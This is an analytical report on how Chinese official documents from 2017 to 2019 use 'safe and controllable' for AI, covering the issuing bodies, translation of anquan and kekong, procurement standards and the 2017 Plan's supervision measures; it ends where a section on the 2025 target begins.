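# "Safe and controllable" AI in Chinese official documents, 2017 to 2019

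## Which documents are at issue, and how official is each?

"Safe, reliable and controllable" is a set phrase in Chinese official writing about artificial intelligence (AI). The State Council, China's cabinet, used it in July 2017 in the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan), which set goals for the technology up to 2030. A committee of experts under the Ministry of Science and Technology repeated it on 17 June 2019 in the Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence (the Governance Principles). A few weeks earlier, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, had released the Beijing AI Principles (the Beijing Principles). The Beijing Principles do not use the phrase in their English text, but they call for continuous work on the reliability and "controllability" of AI systems. The Chinese word for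 "safe", *anquan* (安全), also means "secure", and the word for "controllable", *kekong* (可控), does not specify who has control.

The texts differ a good deal in authority. The 2017 Plan comes from a body that can give orders to the rest of the government. The Governance Principles are advice from a committee backed by a ministry. The Beijing Principles are an initiative led by BAAI and endorsed by universities, research institutes and an industry alliance.

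### The State Council and its plan

The State Council, headed by the premier, is China's highest executive body, and the ministries and provincial governments answer to it. It issued the 2017 Plan as Document No. 35 of that year, dated 8 July, and released it on 20 July. The covering notice to the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) is addressed to the governments of all provinces, autonomous regions and centrally run municipalities, all ministries, and all institutions directly under the State Council. Its message is a single sentence, an instruction from a cabinet to its subordinates that ends "please carefully implement" in the English version of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017).

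The opening paragraph in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) adds that the plan follows the requirements of the Communist Party's Central Committee as well as the State Council. (DigiChina is a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.) The closing part makes a high-level "leading small group" for science and technology reform responsible for coordination and supervision. The Ministry of Science and Technology, together with other departments, runs the major research programmes and houses an office dedicated to advancing the plan.

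According to Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, that office was created at a meeting the ministry held on 15 November 2017, with representatives of 15 ministries and commissions. The meeting also launched a committee of 27 members, most of them academics, to advise the government on AI projects. One member was Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who later chaired the committee that wrote the Governance Principles.

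The ministry had its own reasons to want this role. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, described it as a waning ministry that used the plan to stay relevant by linking AI to nearly every other major science programme. This is the judgement of outside analysts, but it fits the fact that the ministry had some part in all three texts.

### What a plan does in the Chinese system

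A State Council plan is not a law. Binding national rules in China take other forms, chiefly laws passed by the national legislature, administrative regulations of the State Council, and rules issued by individual ministries. The 2017 Plan reflects this distinction, since one of its targets is to have a first set of AI laws and regulations in place by 2025.

So the plan's obligations fall on government bodies. Ministries and provinces had to turn the plan into their own measures, and the State Council provided for annual assessments and a mid-term evaluation of their progress. A company that built an uncontrollable AI system in 2017 would not have violated the plan, though it might have broken some other rule.

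DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) explains that State Council plans typically set general priorities, say little about concrete steps, and leave central departments and local governments to work out the rest. Two ministries did so within months. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a three-year action plan with more immediate guidance and some measurable targets. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) presents it as one of several documents "fleshing out" the State Council's text. The Ministry of Education wrote an action plan for universities, and its opening lines, in CSET's *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*, say it was written to implement Document No. 35.

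Later documents also borrow a plan's wording. In 2019 the expert committee used "safe, reliable and controllable" in the preamble of its principles. The short form *anquan kekong* (安全可控, "safe and controllable") still appears among the general requirements of the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), a document on spreading AI through the economy.

There is reason not to read too much into any single phrase of such a plan. Creemers, in his part of the essay with Triolo and others, compared the 2017 Plan to a list of wishes for Santa, with little on how to achieve them beyond spending money. He thought that several of its phrases had no policy purpose and were there to placate parts of a bureaucracy in which drafters need consensus, but he did not say which ones. He also warned against dismissing the plan, because officials use real political influence to draft such a document and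 put considerable resources into carrying it out. The repeated use of the safety phrase in later documents suggests that it was more than padding, though repeating a phrase is easy for an official.

### The ministry's expert committee

The Ministry of Science and Technology set up the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee early in 2019, in March according to New America's *Translation* (2019), or in February according to *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN.

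Xue Lan, the chair, described the committee's job as researching policy recommendations on AI governance and finding areas for international cooperation. It had seven members:

- Xue Lan, Tsinghua University (chair)
- Li Renhan, Shanghai University
- Huang Tiejun, Peking University
- Gao Qiqi, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Zhou Bowen, of the e-commerce company JD.com
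- Yin Qi, of the facial recognition company Megvii

Five of the seven came from universities or the national academy and two from companies. People outside the committee also had some say; the investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting. Liu's report calls the committee "the AI branch of the Chinese government", which overstates its role because it could only recommend.

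The Governance Principles carry the signature of the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (2019), not the ministry's. An English version from the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) addresses "all stakeholders concerned with AI development", who "should observe" eight principles. The text contains no penalties or deadlines and names no agency to check compliance.

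Outside observers have nonetheless described the text as highly official. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), a report from a German institute that studies China, treats the ministry as the issuer and calls the text "the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics to date". A database entry, AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), lists the text as "enacted" by the central government while describing the principles as "aspirational". "Enacted" suggests a legal status that the text does not have. The MERICS description is more defensible if it is read as comparing only ethics documents, since the 2017 Plan comes from a higher body.

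The ministry treated the principles as its own. In May 2019 the science minister, Wang Zhigang, announced that the committee was drafting them, and in June ministry staff and committee members explained them to the press. That October a vice-minister, Li Meng, listed the committee and its principles among the ministry's work on the 2017 Plan. According to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕* (2019), he said they showed China's basic attitude to developing responsible AI. The principles can fairly be described as a statement of position that the ministry supported but nobody was legally required to follow.

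Principles of this kind can take effect through later documents or through voluntary adoption. When the committee issued a longer set of ethical norms in September 2021, it wrote in *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* that the norms were to carry out the 2017 Plan and put the Governance Principles into practice in more detail. Zhang (2019), in *New principles in place for future AI growth*, had already described the principles as a framework for scientists and lawmakers. As for voluntary adoption, Dou (2020), in *China’s AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee’s Head Says*, reported Xue Lan as saying a year after publication that more AI companies had released internal policies based on the principles, but that companies still needed to do more, especially on privacy.

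### BAAI and the Beijing Principles

BAAI was founded after the 2017 Plan and partly because of it. Peking University's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy* (2018) reports that it opened on 14 November 2018, with the science minister and the mayor of Beijing present. Accounts of who founded it differ slightly. DigiChina's 2020 profile names the Ministry of Science and Technology and the city government, whereas the Beijing Municipal Government credits its own science commission and the city's Haidian district. BAAI describes itself as a non-profit research institute with companies, universities and research institutes as founding members. Its backers include Baidu, ByteDance, Megvii, Xiaomi, and Peking and Tsinghua universities. It receives government money and data but has no regulatory powers.

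Zeng Yi, who led BAAI's centre for AI ethics and safety, was the lead drafter of the Beijing Principles. The 15 principles are in sections on research and development, use, and governance. A release note with the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* lists endorsers including Peking and Tsinghua universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institutes for automation and for computing technology, and an industry alliance. The state news agency Xinhua, in a story China Daily ran as *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019), said the alliance involved firms like Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Zeng told Xinhua that he and his colleagues wanted a dialogue with international society, so foreign readers were part of the intended audience.

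Sources disagree about when the Beijing AI Principles were released. New America and a journal reprint, *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), give 28 May 2019. The correct date is 25 May, which the drafters' release note gives. Xinhua reported on 26 May that the unveiling had taken place on Saturday, which was the 25th.

In an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Danit Gal counts this text among documents from bodies that discuss AI ethics "in a formal, government-endorsed capacity" and says it has the science ministry's backing. That is a reasonable description of BAAI, which the ministry helped to create, and of the endorsers, several of which are state institutions. Zeng and Huang Tiejun, BAAI's dean, also sat on the ministry's expert committee during those months, so the Beijing drafters' ideas could easily reach the ministry.

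The Beijing Principles are not necessarily a statement of government policy. "Beijing" in the title refers to the city where most of the signatories work, not to the Chinese government. The release note and Xinhua do not name the State Council or the ministry among the endorsers. This matters most for the principle on long-term planning, which encourages research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Its inclusion is good evidence that scientists at state-backed institutions took the subject seriously enough to put it in a public document, and that leading universities were willing to sign, but it is poor evidence of what the State Council thought. About three weeks later, the ministry's committee, which included Zeng and Huang, wrote only of "increasingly advanced AI".

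In descending order of authority, the texts compare as follows.

| Document | Date | Issuer | Legal force | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Plan | 8 July 2017 (released 20 July) | State Council, as Document No. 35 of 2017 | An instruction within government; creates no duties for companies or individuals | Provincial-level governments, ministries, institutions directly under the State Council |
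| Governance Principles | 17 June 2019 | Expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology | None; advice with the ministry's support | Everyone involved in AI development, including scientists and lawmakers |
| Beijing Principles | 25 May 2019 | BAAI, with endorsements from universities, academy institutes and an industry alliance | None; a voluntary initiative | AI researchers, users and those who govern AI, in China and abroad |

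### General AI, superintelligence and the accident framing

The Beijing Principles mention general AI and superintelligence without defining either, so this report uses the usual meanings. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can do, whereas a face recognition system, for example, does only one. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

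The "accident framing" is the view, found in Western documents, that AI safety means preventing unintended harm from badly designed or poorly tested systems. Later sections compare the Chinese texts with this view. Under this framing, a self-driving car has a safety problem if it misreads a road sign because its makers never tested it in snow. If the car misreads the sign because a vandal altered it, an English-speaking engineer would probably call that a security problem, while a Chinese official could use *anquan* for both problems.

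## What do the Chinese words for “safe” and “controllable” mean?

The word *anquan* (安全) joins a character for peace or calm with one for wholeness. Chinese speakers use it in the terms for seat belts (*anquan dai*), food safety (*shipin anquan*), cybersecurity (*wangluo anquan*) and national security (*guojia anquan*). An English translator has to pick "safety" or "security" each time. Chinese writers can narrow the word's meaning. Engineers, for example, write *gongneng anquan* ("functional safety") for protection against malfunctions and *xinxi anquan* ("information security") for protection against intruders. But the AI documents of 2017 to 2019 mostly use plain *anquan*, or *anquan* with "AI" in front of it, and a reader can't tell from either term which kind of harm the drafters meant.

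In official use, *anquan* also has a political meaning. When Li Shishi, a senior legislative official, presented a draft National Security Law in December 2014, he said China was under pressure to defend its sovereignty, security and development interests abroad and to protect "political security" and social stability at home. He added that national security had a broader meaning than at any time in history. "Political security" here refers above all to the Communist Party's hold on power. An official in charge of AI *anquan* might therefore be as concerned about hacked servers or online protests as about car crashes.

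### How translators have dealt with *anquan*

DigiChina's four translators used both "safe" and "secure" for *anquan* in their version of the 2017 Plan. The opening analysis has "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI", but a few pages later applications are "secure and controllable". They also translated the phrase *anquan jianguan* in two ways, as "security supervision" in the title of the section on oversight and as "safety supervision" in a list of problems for international cooperation.

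Within weeks, the computer engineer Wei Dai complained about the oversight section on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk. He wrote that the translators had used "security" throughout the section instead of working out from context which word fitted, and he posted his own version.

| Chinese phrase | DigiChina | Wei Dai |
|---|---|---|
| *anquan jianguan he pinggu tixi* (section title) | security supervision and evaluation system | safety supervision and evaluation system |
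| *anquan fanghu tixi* | security protection system | safety and security protection system |
| *anquan kekong* | secure and controllable | safe and controllable |
| *anquan renzheng* | security certification | safety certification |
| *guojia anquan* | national security | national security |

He was right that the Chinese need not be translated as "security". The section begins with national security and state secrets but goes on to employment, social ethics, privacy and the testing of AI products, and "security" is an odd heading for most of those. "Safety" has a drawback too, because LessWrong's readers use "AI safety" mainly for the problem of keeping very capable systems from harming people. "AI safety supervision" may suggest to them a programme that the drafters did not have in mind. Wei Dai's "safety and security" for the protection system is clumsy but probably the most faithful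 entry in the table.

By 2019 DigiChina no longer always chose between "safe" and "secure" when translating *anquan*. In its translation of the Governance Principles, published by New America, AI must be "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable", and the fifth principle is titled "Secure/safe and controllable". In the first principle, however, DigiChina translated *anquan* only as "security", in the phrase "societal security".

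Chinese state media did not agree on an English translation either. Zhang (2019) wrote in China Daily's *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* that the document would promote "safe, controllable and responsible use" of AI. Xinhua's wording, as relayed in China Economic Review's *China issues AI governance principles*, was "secure, controllable and reliable". The order of the adjectives also varied in Chinese. A Chinese copy of the announcement has "safe, controllable, reliable" in its introduction, while the preamble by the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee has "safe, reliable, controllable". Neither a translator's choice of English word nor the order of the adjectives is a sound basis for an argument.

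### *Kekong* and *guankong*

*Ke* means "can" and *kong* means "control", so *kekong* (可控) is close to the English "controllable", which likewise leaves open who has control.

A related word, *guankong* (管控), is easier to define because it describes what authorities do when they manage a field and keep it under control. One of the 2017 Plan's targets for 2025 is a capacity for AI *anquan* assessment and *guankong*, and the Governance Principles repeat the pairing. DigiChina's translators rendered *guankong* as "control" in 2017 and "management" in 2019, so the repetition isn't visible in English.

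Either word can apply without the other. A factory robot with a reliable off switch is *kekong* even in a country with no rules on robots. A government can also exercise *guankong* over a technology that nobody knows how to make *kekong*, most simply by banning it.

### The 2014 bank rules

*Anquan kekong* was a term in information technology policy before anyone applied it to AI, and the concern there was mostly about foreign suppliers. Webster (2018), in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, recalled that Chinese media had labelled eight American firms (Cisco, IBM, Google, Qualcomm, Intel, Apple, Oracle and Microsoft) "guardian warriors" because of their deep presence in China's networks. Security-minded officials and analysts spoke of "secure and controllable" systems as the alternative. The "guardian warriors" label predates Edward Snowden's disclosures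 about American surveillance in 2013, but Webster, who had taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries, said the disclosures sharpened the concern.

Banking rules show what the phrase could mean in practice. On 3 September 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission and three other government departments issued opinions (No. 39) on banks' use of "secure and controllable" technology. Detailed guidelines (No. 317) followed on 26 December. According to a summary of the main demands by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, each bank had to raise the share of "secure and controllable" products in its information technology by at least 15 per cent a year, to a minimum of 75 per cent by 2019. (These are presumably percentage points, since five annual steps of 15 make 75.) Banks also had to submit a plan by 15 March 2015, and the regulator would assess them and their vendors every year.

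The guidelines did not rely on a general definition. Their appendix sorted technology into ten categories and more than 60 sub-categories, each with its own requirements, and a product counted as "secure and controllable" only if it met the requirements for its type. The law firm picked out several that mattered to vendors:

- a research and development centre and a service centre in China
- for some products, intellectual property that Chinese citizens or institutions own or control
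- for some products, source code filed with the regulator
- a supply chain whose risks are controllable, which could mean more local vendors

Inspectors can search source code for flaws and hidden access, so this item bears directly on security. The others mostly concern where a vendor works and who owns what. None of them measures how often a product fails. King & Wood Mallesons concluded that the rules favoured domestic vendors, though not expressly. In *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015), KPMG expected significant changes in banks' mix of technology.

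Foreign governments and companies objected. According to Akin Gump's *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China’s Banking Opinions* (2015), the United States Trade Representative thought the rules might conflict with four World Trade Organization agreements, on technical barriers to trade, goods, services and investment.

The Chinese authorities then partly backed down. USITO's *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended* reports that Zhao Zeliang, an official of the Cyberspace Administration of China, told USITO and other foreign trade associations on 16 April 2015 that No. 317 was on hold for consultation and revision. The notice to banks was dated 13 April. Zhao said that parts of the guidelines did not fit China's national principles and positions, but that the government would still require the banking regulator to improve security. USITO's account mentions only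 No. 317, not No. 39, which contained the 75 per cent target.

The suspension did not settle what the phrase meant. In July 2016 the US-China Business Council complained in *Technology Security and IT in China* that the government was promoting domestic products under the ambiguous label "secure and controllable". In the council's survey that year, 79 per cent of member companies said they were somewhat or very concerned about Chinese policies on information flows and technology security. The council represents American firms that want to sell in China, so its complaint is to be expected, but the requirement for Chinese-owned intellectual property gives the complaint some support.

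### From a banking circular to national law

China's legislature passed the National Security Law on 1 July 2015, eleven weeks after the notice to the banks. DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2015) is an English version. Article 25 commits the state to making three things *anquan kekong*: core network and information technologies, critical infrastructure, and the information systems and data of important fields. The article has no percentages or list of approved products, but it put the phrase in a statute that any ministry could cite later.

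Ni Guangnan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, cited it in a Global Times article in June 2017, less than a month before the date on the 2017 Plan. He argued that government offices should not buy a special edition of Microsoft's Windows 10. He wrote that network security has two measures, *anquan* and controllability, and that a product with normal functions and performance can pass on *anquan* but fails on controllability if its vendor can manipulate or monitor it.

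Ni's *anquan* is close to "works properly", which English speakers would call safety or reliability. His *kekong* covers the threat from a hostile or compromised outsider, which is what "security" usually refers to in English. Ni was also arguing for Chinese-made Linux systems, and his definition suits that argument because Windows could not pass the *kekong* test, however thoroughly it was checked for ordinary faults. He reported that officials reviewed the government edition of Windows in 2015 and that it failed.

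### Three rights of the user

The most careful official definition is in *Controllability Evaluation Index for Security of Information Technology Products* (2018), the general part of the national standard GB/T 36630. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the national standards body issued it on 17 September 2018, between the 2017 Plan and the Governance Principles, and it took effect on 1 April 2019. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so companies need not follow it unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires them to.

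The standard treats *anquan kekong* as a property that protects the user of a product from its supplier. The user has three rights:

- **Control of data.** The supplier does not obtain the user's data in any form without authorisation.
- **Control of the product.** The supplier does not operate or manipulate the user's product over a network without authorisation.
- **Choice of product.** The supplier does not exploit the user's dependence, for example by withholding reasonable security support, forcing updates or maliciously cutting off supply.

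Scoring has two stages. The evaluator first checks any "priority" items, and if the product fails one, it scores zero and the evaluation ends. In the standard's example, a processor scores zero if a court has found that it infringes someone's intellectual property and the supplier has not properly resolved the matter. Priority items depend on the technology, and some types of product may have none.

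A product that passes this stage moves on to the "general" items, which follow its life cycle. The first group covers research, development and production. The second covers the supply chain, where the evaluator asks whether the supplier can keep delivering, whether the core components are themselves secure and controllable, and whether each link is traceable and stable. The third covers operation and maintenance, including how promptly the supplier provides service and how it handles the user's data from collection to destruction. The evaluator examines samples and documents from the supplier, also does part of the evaluation on site, and has to apply the same scoring rules to similar products.

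The standard is much more neutral than the bank rules. The three rights don't mention nationality, and the standard requires its measures to be objective and non-discriminatory, possibly in response to the complaints of 2015. A foreign company could in principle respect all three rights, but it might still lose points on supply if its own government could order it to stop selling to China.

The other parts of the series apply the scheme to processors, operating systems, office software and, in *信息安全技术 信息技术产品安全可控评价指标 第5部分* (2018), general-purpose computers. None is about AI. In 2019, someone assessing whether a face recognition system was *anquan kekong* could use the general part to ask who received the images, but would learn little about how accurately the system recognised faces.

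### *Zizhu kekong*: control through domestic technology

Chinese officials and engineers also use *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), which translators write as "autonomous and controllable" or "indigenous and controllable". "Autonomous" is misleading in a text on AI, because it refers to the autonomy of China or a Chinese firm, not of machines.

A 2024 draft industry standard from the Zhongguancun Hua'an alliance, an industry body for the protection of critical infrastructure, defines both phrases. It copies its definition of *anquan kekong* from GB/T 36630. It uses *zizhu kekong* only for a product that meets the standards for *anquan kekong* and also does not depend on foreign countries or companies for core technology, materials, parts or production processes. Under these definitions, a product can be *anquan kekong* without being *zizhu kekong*, but not the reverse.

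The draft also turns the idea into arithmetic. An evaluator calculates a program's "code autonomy rate":

(components developed in-house + open-source components from China) ÷ all components

A rate of 95 per cent or more earns five points, 85 to 94 per cent earns four, 70 to 84 per cent earns three, and so on down to one. The evaluator multiplies these points by two other scores out of five, one for valid open-source licences and one for freedom from known vulnerabilities.

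A program with perfect licences, no known vulnerabilities and a rate of 84 per cent scores 3 × 5 × 5 = 75, a "medium" grade. At 85 per cent it scores 100, a "high" grade. A program can therefore lose points for foreign components even when nobody has found anything wrong with them. Domestic origin does not guarantee a high grade either, since a wholly Chinese program full of serious vulnerabilities scores 5 × 5 × 1 = 25, the lowest grade. The formula counts a trivial date picker as much as an encryption library, which seems a poor way to measure dependence.

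This draft is much later than the three AI texts and more precise than ordinary usage was. Ni used both phrases in a single 2017 article, calling for *zizhu kekong* replacements in one sentence and an *anquan kekong* technology system in another. Foreign companies suspected that the milder phrase, *anquan kekong*, was a euphemism for the stricter one. They had some reason to suspect this in bank procurement, but GB/T 36630 distinguishes the two ideas.

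### Four senses of "controllable"

By 2019, a Chinese official could have meant several things by *kekong*, depending on who has control and of what. Four senses cover most of the official uses, and this report gives each a short name.

| Sense | Who has control | Of what | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier independence | The user, or China as a country, rather than a vendor | Chips, software and data | The bank rules, Article 25, GB/T 36630 |
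| Regulatory reach | Government | How a technology develops and spreads | The 2017 Plan, on keeping AI development within "secure and controllable" bounds |
| Engineering controllability | Developers and operators | How a particular system behaves | The Governance Principles, on improving the controllability of AI systems |
| Human command | The people who use or oversee a machine | A capable machine's actions | The expert committee's 2021 norms, on the right to halt an AI system at any time |

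The noun next to the phrase is usually the best clue to its meaning. If a text calls for the controllable "development" of AI, it probably means control by the government, because development happens across a whole industry. "AI systems" suggests an engineering property, particularly where controllability appears alongside reliability and explainability, as in the fifth of the Governance Principles. Human command is easiest to recognise because the writer has to mention people, as the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee did in its 2021 norms, which require AI to remain under human control.

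Even so, some sentences remain unclear. The 2017 Plan says in one place that China should occupy the "commanding heights" of technology and that applications should be "secure and controllable". An official who had worked on the bank rules would probably read this as a call for Chinese chips and software, but an engineer could just as reasonably read it as a call for products that behave as intended. The drafters needed consensus and may have been happy with both readings.

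In English-language writing on advanced AI, "control" often means people's ability to correct or stop a system more capable than themselves. The older policy documents used *kekong* for vendors and their products. That history makes it less likely that the drafters of 2017 were thinking about machines escaping human control, and the word alone is weak evidence that they were. A passage describing such a machine would be better evidence.

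### A self-driving car with foreign chips

A hypothetical company in Shenzhen runs a fleet of self-driving taxis on American-designed chips. The cars have done well in tests, including in snow, and they record the reasons for each manoeuvre. A safety driver sits behind the wheel of each car, and the city can withdraw the company's permit.

The taxi passes three of the four tests. Its engineers can predict and adjust what it does (engineering controllability), the driver can brake (human command), and the city can take the fleet off the road (regulatory reach). It has problems with the fourth, supplier independence, and how serious they are depends on the definition. If the chip maker collects no data and has no remote access, the company's first two rights under GB/T 36630 are intact. Its free choice of product is less secure, because it depends on a continued supply of the chips. That supply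 can stop even if the supplier is willing to sell. In 2018, as Webster noted, the US Commerce Department moved to cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American components. The taxi does not qualify as *zizhu kekong* at all, because core parts are foreign.

Now suppose the company switches to Chinese chips and adapts its software in a hurry. The new cars sometimes brake late in snow, and the engineers cannot work out why. The fleet depends less on foreign suppliers, so a procurement officer checking a list of approved vendors would see an improvement. But the cars are less controllable in the engineering sense, and a passenger would not consider them better.

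Suppose instead that the company keeps the original, well-tested cars but removes the driver, steering wheel and brake pedal, and has nobody monitoring them remotely. The cars drive as predictably as before, and the city can still order the fleet off the roads tomorrow. But if a car heads towards a flooded road tonight, nobody can stop it, so the cars are no longer under human command.

A remote stop button would restore control. If the taxi company's own staff hold the button, there is no problem. If the American chip maker holds it, a person can stop the car, but the taxi company now depends on a foreign vendor that could halt its whole fleet. If the vendor pressed the button without the company's authorisation, it would violate the company's right under GB/T 36630 to control its own product.

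## What does the 2017 development plan say about safety?

*Kekong* ("controllable") occurs three times in the Chinese text of the 2017 Plan, each time next to *anquan*. The Plan applies it to the development of AI in the opening overview, to applications in the outline of the overall strategy, and to development again in the section on supervision. It never applies the word to a particular machine.

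Other safety material is scattered through the research lists, the targets and a later section on "guarantee measures", which also covers taxes, patents and training. Some of it is hard to recognise in English because the usual translation, by DigiChina, has errors in several of the relevant passages.

### Controllable development and controllable applications

The plan's overview has a paragraph on the "uncertainty" of AI development. It lists four expected problems: changes in the structure of employment, shocks to law and social ethics, violations of privacy, and challenges to the norms of international relations. It says these would affect government administration, economic security, social stability and global governance. The plan therefore says China should minimise the risks and ensure the "safe, reliable, and controllable development" of AI.

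None of the four problems requires a machine to malfunction. A flawless face recognition system can still violate privacy, and a welding robot is more likely to replace a welder if it works well. "Controllable" here means controllable by the government, through regulation. Wang Zhigang, then a vice-minister of science and technology, understood it similarly. The day after the Plan's release, Xinhua quoted him calling AI a double-edged sword. He repeated the four problems almost word for word and said AI had to get onto a safe, reliable and controllable "track of development".

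The use in the overall strategy is harder to classify, but on balance engineering controllability is the better reading. The Plan calls for China to be ahead in theory, to occupy the commanding heights in technology, and to have applications that are *anquan kekong*. Supplier independence is a possible meaning, since the overview admits that China lagged in core algorithms, high-end chips and basic software. But the items on theory and technology already cover national strength, so a demand for domestic products would largely repeat them. The Plan also uses *zizhu*, the word for domestic technology, when it calls for China's own self-driving platform, but it never uses the set phrase *zizhu kekong*.

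In the supervision section, the verb shows that "controllable" again refers to the reach of regulation. The plan aims to *guizhi* (规制, "regulate") the development of AI "within a safe and controllable range". This meaning is lost in the English translations. In DigiChina's version, development merely "falls with the sphere of secure and controllable". Wei Dai's retranslation of the section, which corrected other problems, has development that "remains safe and controllable", which also omits the idea of regulation. A second full translation, the Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *A New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), has only "safe" at this point, so "controllable" appears two times in that version instead of three.

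None of the three senses is human command, meaning that a person can overrule or stop a machine. The closest wording is "human in the loop", which appears in the lists of research topics and platforms. There it describes a type of AI that combines human and machine abilities, and the plan does not make it a condition for using AI safely.

### How supervision was supposed to work

The plan's supervision section, a single paragraph in the Chinese, begins by calling for more research on how AI affects national security and official secrets. It also calls for a protection system that combines people, technology, equipment and management, and a mechanism for *anquan* monitoring and early warning. The plan does not specify what the mechanism should watch for. It could cover hacked systems, leaked data and dangerous new abilities, but its position directly after state secrets suggests that threats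 to the state took priority.

Next come forecasting and risk assessment. Officials should track where the technology is going, assess risks and act before problems appear.

The plan then describes an "open and transparent" system of oversight with two tiers, accountability for design and supervision of use, and gives them equal weight. Together they should cover the whole process, from algorithm design to product development and use. If a hospital bought a program to read X-rays, for instance, the program's designers would answer for how they built it, and a regulator would supervise how the hospital used it. DigiChina's English translation is garbled here ("application of the supervision of a two-tiered regulatory structure") and loses the equal weight given to design and use.

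The paragraph does not name a regulator. It also does not specify whether designers need approval in advance or are only held responsible for harm afterwards. The Chinese word for accountability, *wenze* (问责), usually implies being held responsible afterwards.

The plan also calls for companies and industry bodies to regulate themselves, and for heavier punishment for abuse of data, violations of privacy and breaches of ethics. The list ends in "and other such conduct", so it is not exhaustive, but the offences it names all involve people misusing AI. A company that sold an unreliable product in good faith would not obviously be guilty of any of them.

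The plan's next sentence calls for research on cybersecurity technology for AI and better protection of AI products against attack. "Security" is the right translation here because the Chinese term is *wangluo anquan*.

The paragraph finishes with testing. The drafters wanted a continuing evaluation of AI research and use, with test methods and indicators for:

- complexity
- risk
- uncertainty
- explainability, or how well people can understand why a system produced a result
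- potential economic impact

A testing platform that works across different fields would support safety certification and the evaluation of "key performance".

This is an odd list. Engineers can test whether a program gives reasons for its decisions, but not what it will do to the economy. "Risk" is a separate item, although it is presumably what the other tests are supposed to reveal. The list omits robustness, a system's ability to keep working correctly under unusual inputs, disturbance or attack, although the sentence on cybersecurity covers part of it. The Plan uses only the verb "promote" for certification, so it does not require a product to be certified before it goes on sale.

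The Plan gives testing some support elsewhere. It calls for five types of research platform, including one for "basic data and safety testing". Platforms of this type would provide public data, standard test sets and cloud services, along with models and tools for evaluating the safety of AI algorithms and platforms. Both English versions call them "security detection" platforms, which could be misread as referring to software for detecting intruders. Few of the other safety measures have a matching item in the research programme.

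### Rules for cars, robots and designers

Some of the Plan's more specific safety measures are outside the supervision section. In its section on laws and ethics, the Plan names self-driving vehicles and service robots as fields where the government should quickly write safety regulations. The stated aim is to lay a legal foundation for the rapid application of new technology. The Plan thus treats safety rules partly as a way to get products into use. This is sensible, since a carmaker may hesitate to sell a self-driving car if it does not know who pays for a crash.

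The same section covers research on civil and criminal liability and a system for tracing decisions and holding people accountable. The plan also calls for clarifying the "legal subjects" (*falü zhuti*, 法律主体) of AI. In law, a subject is a person or body that can have rights and duties. The phrase could refer to designers, owners and users, or leave room for treating an AI system as a legal person. DigiChina's translation, "the main body of AI", conveys neither idea.

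Two other measures come closer to preventing accidents. One is to assess the potential harms and benefits of AI, and the other is to prepare solutions for emergencies in complex situations involving AI. The Plan gives no example, but a self-driving bus that stops on a level crossing would presumably qualify. The section on industry also calls for standards for the safe use of robots and a set of *anquan* rules for them. DigiChina translated these rules as "security norms", although the obvious worry with a factory robot is that it might injure someone.

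### Jobs first, social ethics later

The 2017 development plan sets priorities for risk in one clause of its supervision section, under which officials should focus on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

A separate section addresses the concern about jobs by providing for lifelong learning, vocational courses and retraining. One aim is to help two groups move to new work: people in simple, repetitive jobs and people who have lost their jobs because of AI. DigiChina's English translation omits the second group. It refers only to "the smooth transfer of simple and repetitive workers due to AI", and the translation by the Foundation for Law and International Affairs makes a similar mistake. An English reader could think that the State Council expected AI to move workers to new jobs without making any of them unemployed.

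Large-scale unemployment could threaten the economic security and social stability that the overview mentions, so unemployment fits better under *anquan* than under "AI safety", a term many Western readers would not apply to it.

"Social ethics" is much vaguer. The Plan does not define it, but nearby passages suggest that it covers, among other things, privacy, an ethical framework for cooperation between people and machines, and a "multi-level" structure for moral judgements. The Plan also calls for a code of conduct for people who research and design AI products. The term could stretch to include machines that act against human wishes, but no passage in the Plan makes that connection. The Plan's most forward-looking discussion of risk is about ethics and does not mention loss of control.

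The Plan's last section gives the press a role in dealing with the social, ethical and legal challenges of AI, through timely "guidance" of public opinion.

Elsewhere the plan treats AI as a source of *anquan*. Its overview says that AI can warn of major developments in infrastructure and public safety, detect changes in what groups of people think and feel, and play an "irreplaceable" role in maintaining social stability. A later section covers police equipment that combines video analysis with biometric identification, and early warnings for unsafe food, earthquakes and floods. A city's network of smart cameras could therefore count as a gain for *anquan* under one section and a threat to privacy under another. The plan does not discuss what officials should do when the two conflict.

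### The target for 2025

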